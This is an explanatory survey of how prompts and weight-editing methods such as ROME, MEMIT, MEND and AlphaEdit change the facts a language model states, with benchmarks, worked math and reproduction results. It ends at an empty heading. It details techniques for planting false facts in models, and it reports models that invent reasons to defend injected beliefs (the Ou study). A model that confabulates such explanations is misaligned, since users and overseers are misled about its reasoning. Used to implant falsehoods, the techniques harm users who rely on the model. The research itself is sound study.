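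The high rates in the first column partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and Claude 52.0%. But both models followed the false sentence for 98.7% of the best-known third of the questions, so these gaps can't fully explain the rates. Each document was a single invented sentence, and a few were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the US politician Rand Paul. Ordinary documents might produce different rates.

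Small changes in wording can also determine whether a model follows the prompt or its training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 open models something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them about the same fact. Larger models more often gave the answer learned in training, though model families differed widely. In the most extreme case, rephrasing the question alone changed the share of such answers by at least 80 percentage points. A result from one form of prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat its context in general.

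### How context rearranges activations

The prompt can also change the geometry of a model's associations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), randomly placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4-by-4 grid. They generated a long sequence by repeatedly stepping from one word to a random neighbour, and ran Llama 3.1 8B on it. At several points they averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens. As the sequence grew, these averages came to form the same grid.

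To measure the change, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) |h(i) − h(j)|²

The sum runs over all pairs of words. A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, and h is a word's average vector. The energy falls as the vectors of neighbouring words move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions began to improve rapidly.

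In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four other open models and found that a few hundred tokens were often enough for the activations to match the grid as well as they ever did. The best match came after 100 to 1,550 tokens, depending on the model and set-up, and after 850 or fewer in 15 of 16 cases.

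Strong existing associations survive this process. Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a new circular order. The usual order still dominated the two main axes of the model's activations, while the new order appeared on the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted the next day according to the new order.

The new geometry affects the model's predictions but only partly explains them. When Park and colleagues moved a word's activation to another word's position along the two main axes of a ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the move.

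Lepori and colleagues found that models often can't use the new links for anything else. The four models they tested usually continued the sequence correctly when it appeared at the start of the model's own reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message instead, although their activations matched the grid equally well. They also did poorly when they had to infer a rule such as "go two steps down" from examples and apply it to a new word. Accuracy was only about 40% on the smaller grid. Finding a map of the associations in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model can reason with them.

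### Instructions to be fair

With social associations, an instruction can improve a model's explicit answers while leaving its indirect behaviour biased. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt described the employer realistically.

To measure such indirect bias, Bai and colleagues built a Word Association Test for chatbots. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it works. The prompt lists career words and family words in random order, and the model must write a man's name, such as "Ben", or a woman's, such as "Julia", next to each. The score is

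share of career words paired with the man + share of family words paired with the woman − 1

A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype. If a model pairs 7 of 8 career words with Ben and 6 of 8 family words with Julia, its score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.625.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied a similar test to seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when the researchers asked them outright, but in most results of the association test they linked negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". The study also cites Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper on prejudice against speakers of African American English as part of the evidence that reducing explicit bias can amplify implicit bias.

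Those seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for the chatbots of December 2026. In Abdullah X's surname study, the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash showed the reverse mismatch, with a strong stated association but even decisions. In the 2026 retest of Bai and colleagues' task, step-by-step reasoning reduced implicit bias only in some cases.

A follow-up question can also expose a bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed one of Bai and colleagues' association tasks, and when the researcher asked "could you be wrong?", its reply identified the bias in its first answer. Such a reply may help someone about to rely on the answer, but it doesn't show that the association has changed.

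### How a prompted change comes undone

A prompted change lasts only while the text is in the context window, and even then the model may attribute the claim to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source, though further training can make it present such facts as its own knowledge. A company's chatbot may therefore add "according to the information provided" to a correction that the company wants stated plainly.

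A user can also contradict the prompt. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) compared this with contradicting a change made inside the model. Ou altered the activations of six open reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, so that they treated a different topic as the one the user had requested. Warnings rarely restored the real topic, and the models sometimes invented a reason for the mismatch, such as a mistake by the user. In one 7-billion-weight model, 29% of the responses after a warning contained an invented reason. The warning did correct a similar change made in plain text. The internal change required write access to the activations, and it is not known whether larger closed models would react the same way.

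Unrelated text has less predictable effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, but lowered it by up to 38.8 percentage points in the newer Ministral-3 family. In the Pythia models, true sentences about other countries' capitals generally weakened the false statement's effect, and longer text weakened it more. A coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim strengthened its effect in all 31 models.

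## Rewriting single facts in the weights, 2020 to 2023

To last beyond the prompt, a correction has to change the model's weights, ideally without affecting anything else the model has learned. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers developed several ways to do this. Some methods trained the model, or a helper network, until the model gave the new answer. Others were based on the idea that a fact is stored in particular weights, where researchers can find and overwrite it.

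### Fine-tuning with a limit on every weight

The obvious way to change a fact in a model is to fine-tune it on sentences that state the new fact. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, tried this on BERT-Base, a model with 110 million weights. They first trained it on 34,039 facts, after which it answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly. They then changed 32 facts and fine-tuned only the last layer on the new versions. Accuracy on the changed facts reached 82.5%, but accuracy on all the others fell to 1.1%.

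Their remedy was to limit how far each weight could move:

minimise the average error on the new facts, subject to |θ(i) − θ₀(i)| ≤ δ for every weight i

θ₀ is the original set of weights, θ is the new one and δ is the limit. If a training step takes a weight past the limit, the program moves it back to the limit. If δ is too small, the model still gives its old answers, and if it is too large, the model loses the other facts again. Training the last layer with a well-chosen limit gave 77.8% accuracy on the changed facts and 43.4% on the others.

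The method worked less well with larger batches of changes. With 512 changed facts, accuracy on the unchanged facts was only 21.1%, even when training the best of three layers. As the number of changes grew, the best layer to train moved from the last to the first, and the researchers could find it only by trying several.

### Networks that learn to edit

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight using the gradient, which gives the direction and amount of change that should reduce the error. A model updated with the gradient from a single example tends to overfit, so it may learn the answer to the exact question but not to its rewordings. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained small editor networks to turn this gradient into a better edit, a method they called MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition).

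The difficulty is size. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers, too many for a small network to take in. But for one token, this gradient is always the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ describes how the error depends on the layer's output. The editor therefore needs only these 20,000 numbers. It returns adjusted versions of both vectors, and the edit is

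new W = W − α δ′u′ᵀ

where δ′ and u′ are the adjusted vectors and α is a learned step size.

To train the editor, the researchers repeatedly apply a sample edit, then measure the edited model's error on a rewording of the question and the change in its predictions on an unrelated input. They adjust the editor to reduce both and leave the original model unchanged.

On GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 88% of the test inputs, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning, and damaged the model's general predictions less. In a smaller model, an edit that replaced Theresa May with Boris Johnson as UK prime minister also worked for the question "Who is the UK PM?" But an edit to the president of Mexico also changed the model's answer for the country's vice president to the new president's name.

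MEND also became less reliable when it made many edits at once. On a model with 139 million weights, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 simultaneous edits and 67% for 125. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the editor learns to edit one particular set of weights, so it becomes less effective as successive edits change them.

### Causal tracing

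Neither method requires anyone to know where the model keeps a fact. Meng and colleagues tried to find out before they edited anything, using a procedure they called causal tracing. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
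3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of the activations that matter most.

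The researchers traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points. This was surprising because the model computes that activation before it processes the words after the subject, such as "is in downtown". The researchers then restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

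They concluded that feed-forward components in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name, and that attention in later layers carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. Individual facts can differ from this pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

### A layer as a store of keys and values

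A feed-forward component contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the activation into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into the component's output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject, v as a value that holds information about it, and W as a memory that returns the right value for each key.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) adds one new pair to this memory. For "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it needs a key k\* and a value v\*:

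- The key is the average of the vectors k that the model produces at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" when various random texts precede the name.
- The value comes from a search by gradient descent. The program looks for an output vector that makes "Rome" probable after the prompt, while keeping the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what it was. The search changes no weights.

Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that disturbs these pairs as little as possible but returns the new value exactly:

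minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution takes four steps:

1. Assume that training has already made W the best fit to the old pairs. The standard condition for such a fit is WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. The constraint adds one term to this condition, with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier): ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ. This gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
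4. Insert this into Ŵk\* = v\* and solve for Λ, which gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. The formula no longer contains the old values V, so the edit can be made without knowing what else the layer stores. C does depend on the old keys, but the researchers estimate it from 100,000 keys that the model produces when run on Wikipedia text.

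### The update on a two-by-two matrix

Suppose keys and values have only two coordinates. In a value, the first coordinate supports the answer "Paris" and the second supports "Rome". The layer already stores the Louvre, with key (2, 0), and the Colosseum, with key (0, 1). Let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. The Eiffel Tower has the key (2, 1), so its value is also (2, 1) and the model answers "Paris". The edit should change this value to (1, 3).

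C is the sum of kkᵀ over the two stored keys, which gives the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The update is then:

1. C⁻¹k\* = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1)
2. (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2
3. Λ = ((1, 3) − (2, 1)) / 2 = (−0.5, 1)
4. Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ has the rows (−0.25, −0.5) and (0.5, 1)
5. Ŵ has the rows (0.75, −0.5) and (0.5, 2)

The last column of the table shows the result of leaving out C and making the smallest change to W that gives the Eiffel Tower its new value.

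| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value after an update without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Louvre | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 2) | (−0.2, 1.4) |

Both updates change the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome, but the update without C also changes the Louvre's. C records how heavily the stored keys use each direction, and ROME changes the matrix less along the heavily used directions. ROME's update still shifts the Louvre's value towards Rome, because the Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's.

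### CounterFact and ROME's first results

Earlier tests of editing were too easy. They often used target answers to which the model already gave a high probability, and they checked locality with randomly chosen facts, which an edit is unlikely to disturb. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially give a low probability. One record places Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Each record includes two rewordings and, to test locality, ten prompts about similar subjects, such as other organisations based in Ankara.

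These were the original results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, each measured by whether the right one of the two answers was more probable:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

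ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts written after 50 different edits. They chose ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as those from limited fine-tuning, but found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning the attention weights instead of using ROME. The fine-tuned model completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", but when asked what the tower was, it described it as a symbol of France. The model edited with ROME described the tower as the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St Peter's Basilica. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that attention is a poor place for such edits because its output at one position mixes information from other positions, so an association stored there can't stay local.

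### Thousands of facts at once with MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its results worsened after more than a few dozen edits in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches of edits with a method called MEMIT.

First, it replaces the strict constraint with a compromise. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods try to preserve old pairs and memorise new ones, but ROME demands an exact match for the new pair while MEMIT only minimises the total squared error. Setting that error's derivative to zero gives the change to the matrix:

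Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the differences between their new and current values. C₀ serves the same purpose as C, but is multiplied by a number that sets how much the old associations count. In the two-by-two example, if old and new pairs count equally, MEMIT would move the Eiffel Tower's value to (1.33, 2.33), two-thirds of the way to its target. In return, the Louvre's value would shift only to (1.67, 0.67).

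Second, MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, tracing pointed to the feed-forward components of layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the program searches for an activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer, and calculates how far the current activation is from it. It changes layer 3 to close about a sixth of the gap for all facts together. Then it runs the model again, because the change has altered the activations in the layers above, and uses layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains. It continues this way up to layer 8, which closes the rest.

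After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the results were:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

MEND scored high on locality only because it had left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning left the model unable to write coherent text, despite respectable scores in the table. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT still reached 97.2% efficacy and 70.8% locality. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method struggled to change which sport the model associated with an athlete.

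These scores don't measure whether the model draws the right conclusions from a new fact, and they cover only a single large batch of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that even MEMIT gradually damages other facts when edits are made one after another.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

ROME and MEMIT seemed to confirm causal tracing because their edits succeeded in the middle layers, where tracing had located facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers, and checked whether edits to a fact worked better at the layers where tracing found more of it.

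The tracing results did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 overwrote them successfully.

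ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result for rewordings and neighbouring facts, and with MEMIT and limited fine-tuning. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit copied the tracing procedure, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

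Their suggested explanation, which they did not test directly, is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They also defended part of the original finding. Tracing had highlighted the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there on average. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact while it answers, but not necessarily where a change would be most effective.

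The dispute also bears on whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that effective rank-one edits should exist in any feed-forward layer that lies between two components exchanging the relevant information, even if the layer plays no part in recalling the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change behaviour as effectively as training the full model. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the Eiffel Tower's location.

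### Where the question stands in 2026

Newer studies have found that tracing effects match editing success more closely in some models than in others. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech as well as text, layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Both studies compared averages across layers or positions, so their results don't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts.

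The practical gain from tracing can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers. Efficacy was 95.2% with tracing and 94.8% with the last three layers. Tracing did better on a finer-grained test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%) and worse on the matching test of locality (17.4% against 19.8%).

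The trace for a single fact may not be stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. General rules may also lack a single location. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a rule's formula and its description in words depend on different groups of layers from its concrete instances, so it edits the groups separately.

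Many researchers now test candidate layers directly or skip tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced facts in Google's Gemma 2 2B to choose a range of layers, but also tested MEMIT on eight candidate ranges, using 1,000 CounterFact records for each. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, used ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. Tracing can still suggest a range of layers for an unfamiliar model, but the evidence gives little reason to run it for each fact.

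### Access and computing

All four methods require white-box access because they compute gradients inside the model and change its weights. Outsiders can therefore use them on open-weight models, but can use them on closed models only if the developer grants that access.

The methods need different preparation. Limited fine-tuning requires example sentences and some trial and error to choose the layer and the limit. MEND requires a large set of sample edits and hours to days of training, though a single graphics processor (GPU) is enough even for models with over 10 billion weights. ROME and MEMIT need the statistics for C, computed only once per model and layer.

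After that, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, and a MEND edit takes about a tenth of a second. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98 seconds for MEND, 29 minutes for fine-tuning, 7.4 hours for MEMIT and 12.3 hours for ROME. GPT-J fitted on one A6000, while GPT-NeoX needed two GPUs. MEMIT's time also depends on the set-up. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports about 9 hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, but 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision.

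## What weight edits miss and what they damage, 2023 to 2026

ROME and MEMIT did well when researchers asked for the new fact, reworded the question or checked similar subjects. From 2023, researchers also asked about the consequences of an edit and made hundreds or thousands of edits in a row, and the results were much worse.

### If the Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy

Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether a change carries over to related facts. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, pairs each edit with questions about facts that should change and facts that shouldn't. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, asks multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. For the Eiffel Tower, tests of this kind would look like this:

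| What the question tests | Question | Answer if the Tower is in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
| A step beyond the new answer | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |
| A step before the subject | In which city is the restaurant Le Jules Verne, which is inside the Tower? | Rome |
| The reverse direction | Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower |
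| Another fact about the subject | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron, as before |

Weight edits did poorly on both benchmarks. Edited models often recalled the new fact but failed on questions that used it as one step in a longer chain of reasoning. On RippleEdits, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

One reason edited models fail multi-hop questions is that errors multiply. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the model must reliably produce every fact involved. If it produced each fact 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would answer 64% of two-step questions and 51% of three-step questions. Edits may also fail because of their form. ROME attaches the new location to the key for "Eiffel Tower", which a question about the restaurant may not activate because it never mentions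 the Tower by name.

Edits can also change the model's word choice beyond the edited fact. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that moves the Louvre to London. The model may then become more likely to produce words related to London, such as "Big Ben", whenever the Louvre comes up.

### Why many small edits can ruin a model

A company that corrects its model every week needs each edit to keep working after the next one. Ren, Song and colleagues tested edited models on mathematical problems in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026). Ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and a hundred lowered it almost to zero. With MEND, accuracy was zero after ten edits.

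Their explanation starts from the geometry of activations, which vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. They measure the distortion along a direction k as

R(k) = √n |c(k)| / σ(k)

where c(k) is the change that the edit causes along that direction, n is the number of sample texts and σ(k)/√n is the typical size of the activations along it. A change of 0.1 is only 1% of a typical size of 10, but it is ten times a typical size of 0.01. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ is about 40 million times as large for the strongest direction as for the weakest. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

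Larger distortions were associated with poorer recall of the edited facts, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. These correlations don't show that distortion causes poorer recall, because the two could both worsen as edits accumulate. The theory also relies on approximations that break down over long sequences of edits, and Ren and colleagues call it a falsifiable hypothesis. It offers a mechanism for the damage but doesn't prove that every possible weight edit must cause it.

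### AlphaEdit's protected directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by keeping updates out of the directions that existing knowledge uses. Like MEMIT, their method uses a sample of the keys of stored facts, which form the columns of a matrix K₀. Instead of trading errors on these facts against errors on the new ones, AlphaEdit multiplies the update Δ by a matrix P chosen so that

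ΔPK₀ = 0

The edited layer then gives (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, which means that its output for the sampled keys doesn't change. The method works as follows:

1. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the stored keys use it.
2. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues close to zero (the researchers use a threshold of 0.01), and make them the columns of a matrix Û.
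3. Set P = ÛÛᵀ, which removes everything outside these directions.
4. Find the update that minimises ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the update small and the third protects the earlier edits. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁, as in MEMIT, and I is the identity matrix.

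In the two-coordinate example used earlier for ROME, the keys for the Louvre and the Colosseum span both directions, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit couldn't change anything. Suppose keys have a third coordinate that is zero for both landmarks and has no effect on W's output. The Eiffel Tower's key is now (2, 1, 1), and the target value is still (1, 3), where the first coordinate supports "Paris" and the second "Rome". P keeps only the third coordinate, and the formula gives an update with rows (0, 0, −0.5) and (0, 0, 1).

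| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 2) |
| Louvre | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Arc de Triomphe, not in the sample | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1) |

The Tower moves only halfway to its target because the method also penalises large updates, but "Rome" now outweighs "Paris". The Louvre and the Colosseum don't move. The Arc de Triomphe shifts towards Rome because its key wasn't in the sample and uses the third coordinate.

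Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit also preserved the model's scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits, while scores under the other methods had fallen towards zero. Locality still dropped by more than 21 points, so the mathematical guarantee for the sampled keys didn't protect all neighbouring facts. The advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT already reached 98.6% efficacy in GPT-J without the projection.

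### Where AlphaEdit stops working

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced these three scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models, close to the 50% expected by chance on a test that compares only two answers. At 10,000 edits, efficacy had recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama 3 8B, but not in the other two models. The researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation, so the figure of 5,000 is best treated as a rough warning.

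General abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the model became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B but reached only 45.3% efficacy on Gemma 2 2B, probably because Gemma rescales the output of its feed-forward components, which AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that failure is hard to interpret because the model's scores were close to chance even before editing.

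High scores on CounterFact also say little about what a model writes when it answers freely. Ren and colleagues let edited models write their own answers and had a second model judge the meaning. These are their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model trained to reason step by step, on a set of factual questions called ZsRE:

| Method | Target question | Rewordings | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
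|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| ROME, many edits in sequence | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| AlphaEdit, many edits in sequence | 46.0% | 35.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Retrieval, many edits in sequence | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 15.5% |

Even a single edit usually failed here. An edited model could produce the right next word and then return to the old fact while reasoning, sometimes with an invented explanation to reconcile the two. AlphaEdit largely preserved mathematical ability, even after 100 edits. Retrieval did better than every weight edit on the target facts and their consequences.

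### Half a million updates from Wikidata

Most practical uses of editing involve real changes in the world, not invented facts like those in CounterFact. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built by comparing successive versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024. WikiBigEdit contains 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. Separate questions test rewordings, unrelated facts and two-step reasoning, and some are rephrased in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.

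The researchers compared several ways of updating five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights:

- ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates.
- WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell back to the pre-update level within 10,000 updates.
- Continued fine-tuning used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. It worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined, eventually to the pre-update level or below.
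- Fine-tuning with merging blended the newly trained weights with the earlier ones after each batch. It learned more slowly at first but overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates and forgot little.
- Retrieval fetched the two stored question-answer pairs most similar to the user's question. It was almost perfect on the original questions and scored 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on questions in a character's voice.

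The original questions were easy for retrieval because its store contained them word for word. Retrieval also took up to twice as long to answer. Two-step questions remained a problem because the search found both necessary facts for only 10% of them, and even then the models often failed to combine the facts. Retrieval is the better choice for keeping many separate facts current, but it doesn't solve the problem of updating what follows from them. The comparison didn't include AlphaEdit.

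### Writing the new answer but not choosing it

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether an edited model prefers the new answer when it also sees the old one. They edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. The model then answered multiple-choice questions from its "own memories", choosing between its original answer and the new one. Some versions also let it say that it was uncertain. The researchers call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer but doesn't select it.

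| Method | Writes the new answer | Chooses it | Chooses it after reading a passage for the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit greatly increased how often the model wrote the new answer but barely changed how often it chose it. AlphaEdit changed both but did more damage to unrelated knowledge. AlphaEdit's score rises from 78.0% to 96.2% under a common scoring method that supplies the correct beginning of the answer while the model is still writing it.

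The last column shows that a passage supporting the old answer almost completely reversed AlphaEdit's effect. But unedited models also tend to follow a false sentence in the prompt, so the reversal doesn't prove that the edit was shallow.

Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts three times, first to the new answer, then to a false one, then back to the new one. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer for 79.4% of the facts after the first round but only 56.8% after the third. The third round therefore didn't restore the state after the first, which matters for anyone who expects to correct a mistaken edit later.

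### Changing a politician's recorded views

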